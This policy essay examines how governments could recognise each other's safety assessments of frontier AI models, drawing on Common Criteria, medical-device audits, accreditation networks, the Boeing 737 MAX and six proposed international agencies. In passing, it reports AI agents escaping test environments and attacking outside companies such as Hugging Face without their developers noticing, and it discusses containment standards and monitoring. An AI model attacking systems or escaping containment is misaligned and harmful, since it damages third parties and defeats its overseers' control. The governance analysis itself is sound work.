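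In September 2012 the members' management committee decided to build the arrangement around collaborative protection profiles. Governments, vendors and laboratories write each profile together, listing the security requirements for one type of product, such as network devices. In its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), the committee expected profiles to help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014. Members now recognise certificates that strictly follow a collaborative profile, and otherwise only those up to EAL2, with an optional check of how the vendor fixes flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cyber security agency. Two countries had objected to the EAL2 limit.

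So the members kept recognition where they could compare results and gave up most of it elsewhere. Laboratories complained about both decisions. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) warned that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all", because security depends on examining the content. Laboratories earn more from deep evaluations than from checklists, but the objection is sound. A profile makes results comparable by limiting the evaluator's discretion, and a good evaluator may need that discretion to find an unexpected weakness.

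The second complaint was that new kinds of product have no profile. atsec (2012) quoted a colleague who said that a vendor's own innovation might put its product outside the profiles. Such a product can still get a certificate at a higher level, but other countries only have to recognise it up to EAL2. A developer of frontier models would usually be in this position, because its latest model can do things nobody has yet written requirements for.

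Recognising a certificate does not oblige a government to buy the product. Members can refuse to recognise a certificate when classified information is at stake, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises buyers to also consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin. China uses a version of the same standard but does not belong to the arrangement, so sharing a standard is evidently not enough for rivals to recognise each other's certificates.

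Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still recognises those issued by other members. Its cyber security agency said that evaluating individual products had become less relevant than good design, awareness of threats and a quick response to them. There was also little demand from British customers and developers. The arrangement has still gained members since, mostly countries that recognise certificates but do not issue them.

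### One audit for five regulators

A company that makes insulin pumps may sell them in dozens of countries, and regulators in each want to know whether the factory is well run. The Medical Device Single Audit Program, fully operational since 2017, lets five regulators rely on one audit.

The company hires a private auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditors visit the company's sites and check its quality system, meaning the procedures for design, production, complaints and recalls. They follow a single audit plan that combines the ISO 13485 standard with the extra rules of each participating country where the company sells. They grade every shortcoming from 1 to 5 and send their report to the regulators. They return for shorter audits in the next two years and repeat the full audit in the third. If they find a threat to public health or signs of fraud, they must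 alert the regulators within five working days.

The regulators check the auditing organisations at their offices and accompany them on audits. They can withdraw approval from an organisation that does poor work.

The five countries did not have to harmonise their rules, and each decides how to use the reports. Canada requires the certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the audit in place of its own routine inspections, but still sends inspectors when it suspects a problem. No regulator promises to accept another's approval of the pump itself. Governments evidently find it easier to share an audit of a company's procedures than a decision about whether its product is safe enough.

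### Who accredits the assessors

Both systems depend on competent laboratories and auditors, which in most countries are assessed by an accreditation body. A worldwide network lets accreditation in one country count in another. A team from other countries visits the accreditation body, reviews its procedures against the ISO/IEC 17011 standard and watches its assessors at work. If the body passes, it can sign the recognition arrangement, and the other signatories treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own.

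Until the end of 2025 there were two such networks. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered mainly testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification. They voted in 2019 to form a single organisation, according to *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page by the US accreditation body ANAB. The new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over on 1 January 2026 with one recognition arrangement in place of two. Global ACI (2026) says that existing accreditations remain valid and that regional bodies will continue to organise the peer evaluations.

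The merger should make the system easier for regulators to understand, but it does not change what accreditation can establish. Peer evaluators check the accreditation body, which checks the laboratory, which tests a sample of the product. A laboratory can pass its accreditation visit and still do careless work a month later. Regulators can also refuse a foreign report despite the arrangement, unless their own law or a treaty requires them to accept it.

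### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on one another's assessments for decades. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft design, and authorities elsewhere validate the certificate, usually looking closely only at features that are new or unusual. The UN's aviation organisation audits how states supervise aviation, but it does not approve designs.

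In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other authorities accepted the certificate after a limited review. The aircraft had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

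China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The EU, Britain, Singapore and others followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for an order. Canada and the United States acted on 13 March. The authorities that moved first knew little about the cause, but they decided that two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were enough reason to stop trusting its certificate until someone explained the crashes.

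Investigators later found serious faults in the original assessment. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without fully informing everyone at the FAA who needed to know, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Every authority that relied on the FAA's assessment therefore had the same gap in its knowledge.

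In November 2020, the FAA cleared a modified aircraft to fly. The European and Canadian authorities did their own reviews and did not clear it until January 2021. European test pilots flew the aircraft, and Canada set additional conditions for its airlines. The European agency also said it would examine American designs more closely from then on.

Aviation authorities continued to recognize each other's certificates after a wrong FAA certificate led to deaths, but they did so more cautiously. The larger authorities had the legal power to ground the aircraft at once and engineers who could review its design. A country with neither would have had to keep trusting the FAA or follow another authority's lead.

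Recognition is much harder to sustain when the manufacturer withholds information and the home authority is too close to the manufacturer to notice. Rereading the same documents would not have helped foreign authorities, because the documents were incomplete. They needed access to the design and the staff to examine it. Trust also suffers if the home authority appears to protect a national industry. The FAA may have waited for better data in good faith, but by acting last it made foreign governments less willing to rely on its judgment.

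This danger would be greater for a government relying on American or Chinese assessments of AI models. The developer's home government has a strategic interest in its success, the developer knows far more about the model than any assessor, and few other countries have the staff to repeat the work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The report also calls for comparable, reviewable safety evidence, so the wish for such evidence is not limited to Western governments.

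### Standards, testers and certificates for AI

In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, and regularly review whether its measures work. A certifier can audit a company against these requirements and issue a certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers must be able to do. ISO and IEC have also begun a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119, which covers how to test but not how much danger is acceptable.

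In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) want to make certification the "unifying layer" between countries whose laws differ. They wrote the report for a Canadian centre of expertise on AI and posted it as a paper in January 2026. They propose two certificates, one for the company's management system and one for the product, both based on a single standard. Regulators could then leave much of the checking to accredited third parties, and companies would have to prove the same thing less often. Governments would create demand for certification by favouring certified systems in their own purchasing.

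The plan depends on the accreditation networks, which Faveri and colleagues say must extend their arrangements to AI. The merger may help a little, since there is now one organisation to persuade instead of two. The product certificate is a much bigger obstacle because, although the management standard exists, there is no agreed product standard for frontier models comparable to a Common Criteria profile. As one measure of success, Faveri and colleagues suggest that standards bodies publish technical reports within 18 months of a proposal. This would be fast for a standards body, but by then developers would have replaced the models that prompted the work.

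Their report also stresses that governments will not give up control over AI policy. It therefore recommends a small set of common standards, to which countries can add their own priorities. Regulators in the medical device programme similarly attach national rules to a shared audit.

On 18 May 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026), it is the first initiative of its kind in Asia. The programme will recognise competent independent testers and define what good AI testing looks like. Six firms have shown interest, including the accountancy group PwC and the testing company Resaro.

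This partly fills the gap in accreditation for AI assessors. The programme can draw on a government-backed "sandbox", a supervised trial in which independent testers examined 30 AI applications from 14 sectors. One was a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that junior doctors can ask about guidelines on diagnosis and medication. Health ministries buy systems like this, so an accredited tester's report could be directly useful to them. But a firm that can test a hospital chatbot may not know how to test whether the model behind it could help someone build a weapon.

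Other countries are not obliged to accept a tester's results just because Singapore has accredited the tester. The country's accreditation council is a full member of Global ACI, according to SAC (2026), so the results could be recognized abroad if the council accredited AI testers and the global arrangement covered their work.

**Costa Rica's proposal.** At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Paula Bogantes Zamora, speaking for Costa Rica, said the world needed a common way to prove that AI principles "are being implemented" more than it needed further principles. She proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Before the next Dialogue in 2027, governments would make progress on:

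- shared terminology
- comparable risk classifications
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that work across borders
- methods for evaluating models in several languages.

At the same time they would prepare the way for mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification.

Bogantes Zamora suggested that countries introduce the changes at a pace that suits their institutions, rather than follow uniform rules. She also warned that the countries and companies with the most computing power influence which risks testers measure and whose certificates count. The proposed order of steps is sensible, because governments cannot recognise each other's results until they agree on what the terms mean. The proposal leaves open who would check the assessors and when a country could stop trusting them.

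Even agreeing on terminology may take longer than a year. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the same session that his firm had tried and failed to use AI to match the requirements of different standards and laws. In the ISO standard, for example, "transparency" means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means providing logs and other evidence. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic. He said Japan and its Southeast Asian partners had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with their regional one and found many more similarities than gaps.

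Both may be right, because principles are easier to match than the detailed controls beneath them. An auditor has to check the controls, so Ahmed's experience is the better guide for certification.

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, suggested linking regulatory sandboxes in different countries so that regulators could run joint trials and share the evidence. Regulators who had watched each other test an AI hospital assistant, for example, would know much better whether to recognise each other's reports. The trials would also give smaller countries practice in testing before they had to rely on other countries' assessments.

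### A well-managed company with a dangerous model

A health ministry would learn little about a model's dangerous abilities from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This management-system standard requires a company to assess its risks and act on them, but sets no limit on its models' abilities.

A fraud involving medical devices shows the risk of relying on such audits. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, who announced their visits. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. The EU then pushed certifiers to make unannounced visits and test product samples.

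In AI, honest mistakes may be a more common problem than fraud. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, but the certification did not prevent the configuration error in its tests that it reported in 2026. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting up test environments, but cannot foresee that someone will misconfigure one a year later.

Faveri and colleagues would answer that this is why they want a product certificate as well. That answer is convincing for ordinary applications. Hospitals can specify which questions an assistant must answer correctly and which data it must never reveal, and a laboratory can test both. For frontier models, governments would first have to agree on a list of dangerous abilities, a way to measure each one and the level that counts as too high. Each developer now sets its own thresholds. A certificate issued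 before governments agree would resemble the old EAL4 certificates, where the buyer had to find out what the vendor had chosen to claim.

Model tests cannot fully replace management audits, because audits can cover unreleased systems such as the agent in Australia's Medicare portal. A stricter standard could require independent testing before release, secure test environments and a named person with the power to stop a launch. Assessors can check for all three without agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is.

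The medical device programme therefore seems a more realistic first template for frontier AI than the Common Criteria. Governments could accept one audit of each developer's safety process and still make their own decision about each AI model. This would leave the harder half of the problem unsolved for countries without an institute, because they could not make that decision well.

### Certificates and model updates

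An insulin pump stays much the same for years, whereas a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. Suppose each update has a one in ten chance of changing a dangerous ability enough to matter. After six updates, the chance that at least one has done so is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), so a ministry that relied on a certificate for the original version could well be relying on an outdated assessment.

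A certificate can also go out of date while the product stays the same, because attackers learn new techniques. Partly for this reason, Common Criteria certificates now move to an archive after five years. Five years is far too long for AI, where users regularly find new ways to get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools or instructions. A shorter fixed period would help, but a developer could still release a very different version the day after the assessment.

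Regulators already have ways to reassess a product when something changes. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor that updates a certified product can submit an analysis of the changes. The certification body extends the certificate if the effect on security is minor and requires a new evaluation if it is major.

The FDA goes further for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each updated version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A substantial modification will require a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and the assessor examined at the start will not.

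A recognised certificate for a frontier model could combine these methods. It would name the exact version, the safeguards and the tools that the assessor tested, and it would expire after a few months. Certain events would require at least a partial reassessment before then:

- further training that raises the model's score on an agreed set of danger tests
- access to new tools, such as the ability to run programs or make payments
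- removal or weakening of a safeguard
- a serious incident, or a published method of getting round the safeguards.

The developer would learn of most of these events first, so it would largely decide whether a reassessment took place, and it has a commercial reason to call a change minor. Boeing's late changes to MCAS show how much can go wrong when the assessor is not fully informed of changes. An assessor could reduce the risk by running a short set of secret tests on the commercial model every week and comparing the results with those in the certificate. A sudden rise in scores would reveal an undeclared change, but the tests might miss a gradual change or one in an ability they do not cover.

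AI Verify Foundation argues that AI assurance has to be continuous because the systems keep learning, but monitoring is the service clients request least. It also costs money and requires ongoing access to the model. Governments that want to recognise each other's certificates would probably have to require monitoring.

They would also need to hear about problems at the same time. If the British institute suspended a certificate on Monday and a ministry in Nairobi learned of it on Friday, Kenyan hospitals would keep using the model for four days after its assessor had stopped trusting it. The five-day deadline in the medical device programme is a useful minimum standard for a problem in a factory. For an AI agent that is already attacking other computers, governments would need to send the warning within hours, and each country would need someone with the authority to act on it.

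## What an international agency would do: the designs proposed

Under mutual recognition, every government still has to decide which foreign assessors it trusts. Supporters of an international agency want a shared body to take over part of that work, but they disagree about which part.

### Six functions

An agency could:

- set standards, such as how to test whether a model helps with a break-in and how much help is too much
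- accredit assessors, so that a health ministry knows which laboratories are competent
- test models itself and share the results
- audit national regulators, to see whether they have adequate laws and enforce them
- keep an incident register, to which developers and governments report failures
- convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The ministry in the hospital example would get the most direct evidence from an agency that tested the model. Such an agency would need access to the model, a lot of computing power and scarce specialists, and its results could go out of date with the next update. If ten developers each released an update every month, it would have to do 120 assessments a year. An agency that audited regulators would have much less to do, because few countries are home to a frontier developer. But the ministry would learn only that the regulator in the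 developer's home country is competent.

An incident register helps after something has gone wrong. For example, the ministry might learn from it that an agent built on the same model had escaped from a test environment abroad. Governments could meet earlier, before the developer releases the model, but somebody first has to measure the ability and warn them. Standards and accreditation mainly support the other functions, since testers and auditors need a requirement to check against and a way to show they are competent.

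Six proposals combine these functions in different ways. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to certify countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions, of which the Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to an assurance agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues for an International AI Agency that could eventually inspect data centres. The other three, all from 2026, are the Call for Control; an open letter by more than 400 scientists; and a plan for a small UN testing unit by Gabriele Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme.

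| Design | Sets standards | Accredits assessors | Tests models | Audits regulators | Keeps an incident register | Convenes states | Assurance mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Yes | No | No, but can monitor companies on request | Yes | No | No | The regulator |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Yes | No | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | The regulator or the developer |
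| International AI Agency | Yes | No | Eventually | Yes | No | No | The developer and the regulator |
| Call for Control | Yes | Open | Open | Open | Leaves this to governments | Yes | Open |
| Scientists' letter | Yes, for containment and alignment | No | No | No | Yes | No | The developer's safety process |
| UN testing unit | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | The model |

None of the six proposals makes accreditation a main task, so others would have to solve the shortage of recognised AI assessors. Only the two proposals from autumn 2026, which came after AI agents had attacked outside companies, make the register and the convening role main functions.

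### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, a group of twelve that included two Microsoft employees, want their proposed organisation to certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Each country would regulate its own developers under a shared minimum standard. The organisation's auditors would check that each country had put the standard into law and that its regulator could reliably enforce it. The group borrowed this arrangement from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation, where international bodies already audit governments.

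The group describes three kinds of licence as an example of a standard. A developer would need one licence to operate as a frontier company and another for each model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and their operators could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies.

Member countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling that country advanced chips. The organisation itself would have no power to punish anyone.

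Suppose auditors visit the country where the developer in the hospital example is based. Its law meets the standard, but when the auditors compare the regulator's list of licences with records of chip sales, they find an unlicensed data centre with 3,000 advanced chips. The regulator knew about the data centre but did nothing, because it has only four inspectors and its minister wants the investment. The organisation withdraws the country's certificate.

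The government whose health ministry is involved must now keep the developer's assistant off its market. It must also block a hospital scheduling program from a third country, even though that country is certified, because the program runs on the same developer's model. Members that export chips stop deliveries to the country that lost its certificate. That country can regain it by hiring inspectors and licensing the data centre, and the organisation can send experts to help. There is a precedent in aviation. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved the safety concern.

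A country that cannot set up a regulator quickly can ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, though its own authorities would still have to impose any penalties. Trager and colleagues see this service as a cheap way for poorer countries to take part. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the organisation would be certifying a country based partly on its own monitoring. Assigning the two tasks to separate departments would reduce this conflict.

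In a stricter version of the plan, a country can keep its certificate only if its own law contains the trade restrictions. Sanctions usually fail because each state would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Here the restrictions apply automatically, and a government that doesn't want to impose them has to change the rules first. Trager and colleagues expect this version to be harder to launch. They also warn that if a few large markets left, others could follow one after another.

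That warning points to the design's main weakness. If the United States failed its audit, other members would have to give up most of the leading models, and hospitals that already relied on them would suffer at once. Many governments would probably look for an excuse not to enforce the ban. The threat of a ban works much better against a small country that wants to sell AI abroad, but most frontier models don't come from such countries.

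Trager and colleagues spend more time on the danger that an international body could spread dangerous knowledge. Inspectors with access to the leading developers might learn how to build frontier models and pass this on to a rival state. The group would therefore leave inspections to national regulators, which would act as a "firewall". But the people who write the international standards may still need some sensitive information. If a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, a licensing threshold based on computation becomes ten times too high, and the organisation won't know to lower it unless somebody tells it. States could brief a few trusted officials or recommend a new threshold without explaining why, though the group concedes that such methods would help only in part.

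The ministry would get assurance only about the foreign regulator. The US aviation authority would probably have passed an audit of this kind in 2017, when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which was later grounded after two fatal crashes.

### Four institutions with different tasks

Ho and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight things that international bodies might do about AI, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips. They grouped these into four possible institutions rather than a single agency, and considered what could go wrong with each institution.

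A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities. The UN Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* now do much of this. The group worried that governments would politicise the commission and that it would have too little research to draw on. They suggested the commission could encourage more research by organising conferences and publishing research agendas.

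The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. How much assurance it could give depends on how it monitors. The mildest form is self-reporting by countries or companies, which would leave the health ministry relying on their own accounts. If the organisation audited countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, the ministry would learn something about the regulator. Inspections of large data centres would give it some information about the developer, but governments would find them much harder to accept.

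The specific objection to this organisation is that it would be too slow. International standards take years to negotiate, while a frontier model can be outdated and widely available within a year. Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting a small group of states deal with urgent risks first. They admit that countries left out at the start may be harder to win over later.

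The third institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly. It would provide no assurance itself, but membership could be a reward for accepting the safety rules. That might appeal to the many governments that told the UN they cared most about capacity-building. However, a general-purpose model good enough to be valuable could also help someone do serious harm. The proposal would therefore restrict how models leave the institution and might exclude states likely to use them for hostile purposes. Excluding them would be politically awkward for a body meant to spread benefits widely.

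Finally, an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so they could work on reducing risks. It might produce better test methods for other assessors to use. However, companies might refuse to share their models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the developers that need them.

### An agency that inspects, with chips as the incentive

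Belfield models his agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also helps countries use nuclear technology. The AI agency would develop safeguards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and promote research and access to AI's benefits. Unlike Trager and colleagues, he wants international staff to be able to check companies and data centres themselves. He considers the difference one of degree, because his agency would also certify national regulation.

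He expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. National institutes test a new generation of frontier models.
2. They share data and methods through the Network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first with simple checks such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised.
5. Auditors visit data centres, and may eventually run tests there.

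The first two phases have partly happened, but the third has hardly begun. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ministers planned to work on shared risk thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. As of December 2026, no shared thresholds exist. Belfield wrote his paper in September 2024, before the summit series turned towards access and development, and he relied on the summits for more than they have delivered. But he says building the agency could take decades, as it did for nuclear energy.

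He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to give countries a reason to join. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of advanced chips, so a small group of countries could enforce the rule. Countries could not evade it for long by stockpiling chips, because developers need each new generation to stay competitive.

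Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear comparison. The first is that governments agreed on how dangerous nuclear material was but do not agree about AI. He replies that they agree more than people think and that tests will supply the missing evidence. The second is that software is intangible. He points out that training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are easy to see and expensive to build. The third is that the IAEA has failed. He rejects this, citing assessments that it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

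His second reply matters most because the whole plan depends on it. The agency would concentrate on models that take more than a certain amount of computation to train, a threshold that several governments had set at around 10²⁶ calculations. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four, so more companies could reach it without coming to the agency's attention. Belfield concedes that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his design.

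China is another difficulty. He thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of American fears of espionage. He accepts that the chip agreement could increase tension with China, but argues that current export controls already cut China off from advanced chips and that his plan would at least give it a way to regain access. That only helps if China can join the agency or the agency can certify non-members. Otherwise, a ministry in Nairobi could get assurance about an American developer's conduct but not about a Chinese developer's.

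### What the Call for Control asks for

The Call for Control is much shorter than the academic designs. In the text published by the President of Finland, the leaders address three groups in turn.

They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation", which is close to what the health ministry needs.

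The third demand is that UN member states explore creating the institution for standards, verification and meetings about capability thresholds, building on existing international mechanisms. The institution need only "enable verification", which it could do by sending inspectors or by writing a manual for others to use. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch, goes further than the text in reporting that the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks itself.

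The two leaders behind the proposal may not have the same institution in mind. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, spoke of international bodies, in the plural, that would monitor how others verify the standards, according to his office's Finnish-language press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

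The convening role is the most original and the vaguest part of the proposal. Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that an unreleased model can break into most hospital networks. The leaders do not say whether the developer would have to tell the institution, who would check the result, how soon governments would meet, or whether the developer would have to wait for that meeting before releasing the model. Until governments settle these points and the thresholds, it is unclear whether the institution would provide assurance about models, developers or regulators.

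The launch list has 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* therefore counted Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries, while other outlets wrote of "more than 20" leaders. Three of the 22 are foreign ministers, from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

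France is not on the launch list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted its absence in the headline. Other leaders could still join the statement, and the launch list does not show whether France was among the countries that had done so by November. By then France had launched the Paris Call, which Stubb also backed, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

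The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks the leaders have misunderstood the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He argued that a global agreement takes years to negotiate and that the companies can carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.

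The first two demands partly meet this objection, because companies and governments could act on them without waiting for a new institution. But the statement does not legally require anyone to do so. Spielkamp's alternative would also leave out most of the world. An American court could punish a developer whose agent hacked a hospital in Kenya, but the Kenyan government would still know little about the next model.

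### Containment standards and a public register

On 13 October 2026, scientists including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell called in a letter for an international body with a narrower task. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries and quoted the letter's three recommendations.

The scientists want organisations that develop, test or deploy AI models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment immediately. At first this would usually mean an air gap, which separates a computer from all outside networks. An air gap prevents an agent from attacking a company over the internet, but also from booking a hospital appointment or looking up a new guideline. The international body would therefore develop standards for safer ways to give models outside access. It would also cover alignment, meaning methods for making a model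 behave as its developers intend.

Organisations would also have to report containment failures to the body, which would record them and eventually publish the reports. Other developers could learn from these and change their own test environments, and the health ministry could check whether a developer had a history of escapes and how it had responded.

This would be assurance about the developer's safety process, so the ministry would still need an evaluation of the product.

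Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If LeCun is right, containment standards would still be useful because engineers could follow them. The disagreement matters more for the alignment standards, which address how models behave when the engineering fails.

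The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risk of rogue systems. That may be true within the EU market, but the Act cannot give other countries a shared register.

The register would also be incomplete if only developers reported to it, because they cannot report escapes they miss. OpenAI, for example, did not notice in July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The body would therefore need to accept reports from victims and outside researchers. It would also need governments to make reporting compulsory, because otherwise a developer that reports honestly would look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet.

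### A testing unit for the other 191 countries

Accascina made his proposal in July 2026, soon after the first Global Dialogue. He argues that the UN has dealt with how people use AI but has almost no presence where developers build, test and release it. The British and American institutes examine frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. He asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the assurance that these two countries have.

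His example is the US government's use of export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the government allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. He points out that one government decided who could have a technology that affects people all over the world.

He wants the UN to start with a small, permanent evaluation unit rather than a new agency, using resources it already has, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would then invite developers to extend their existing agreements with the British and US governments to the unit. He thinks companies would benefit because a UN body's results would be credible in markets where people distrust both governments, and one arrangement would spare them separate deals with dozens of countries.

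This design would give the health ministry more direct information about a model than the other five would. The unit could share results with every member state, including those that could never afford their own institute. It could also test models in languages that the American and British institutes neglect, if it hired people who speak them.

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither government seems keen to let a UN body inspect them. Accascina replies to this objection that nuclear inspections looked just as unlikely in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union held most of the technology. The IAEA was operating four years later because both governments had decided they preferred to be able to see what the other was doing.

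The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Trager and colleagues point out that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The two superpowers agreed to a system that mainly limited others. A UN testing unit would have to examine the leading developers in the two most powerful countries. Those countries would gain less and have more secrets to protect.

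The companies' willingness is not enough either. Two months after Accascina published his article, the White House asked them to keep new models from the British institute. If Washington could do that to a close ally with years of testing experience, it could easily do the same to a new unit at the UN.

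## Access and inspection: what an international body can check

An international agency could report only on what it was allowed to see. Whatever its design, governments would have to settle what its staff may inspect, who can refuse them, and what follows a refusal. If a refusal has no consequences, a developer can allow inspections only while the results are good.

In an *inspection*, outsiders examine a site, its records or its systems under a right agreed beforehand, and choose at least part of what they examine. A document review covers only what the company or government sends them. Testing by invitation lets them examine the model itself, but its owner picks the version and the dates and need not invite them again.

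In the hospital break-in example, a document reviewer would read the developer's test report. An invited tester would run new intrusion tests on the version supplied. An inspector could also ask for the tests the report left out, and ask an engineer why one of them stopped early.

Outsiders who check AI developers have mostly reviewed documents or run tests by invitation. International bodies in aviation, finance and nuclear energy have gone further. Microsoft invited experts on these bodies to a workshop in 2023, and its *Global Governance* (2024) concluded that which functions AI needs matters more than which institution it should copy. Microsoft would itself face some of these checks, but the advice is sensible because the three bodies examine quite different things.

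### Aviation: auditing the authority

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited the national authorities that are supposed to inspect airlines. It does not inspect airlines itself.

ICAO's auditors ask a state's aviation authority several hundred standard questions on subjects such as aviation law, pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. They also ask for proof. If the authority has licensed an airline, for example, they ask to see the file, the inspectors' training records and what the authority did about faults it found. They may visit an airline or an airport, but only to check whether the authority is doing its job. ICAO then publishes the percentage of questions that the state answered satisfactorily, which averages about 70% worldwide.

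A state can have a mediocre score without posing an immediate danger. If the auditors find that an authority lets an airline fly that doesn't meet the minimum international standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO then warns other governments and, if the state doesn't fix the problem, tells the public.

ICAO issued a safety warning about Thailand in June 2015, after auditors had found that the country certified airlines without checking them properly. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but national governments can. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

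Auditors can check an aviation authority because it documents its work and because states have agreed in detail on what it must do. Governments comply with these standards because their airlines need to land abroad, and the 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's certificates only if these meet the minimum standards.

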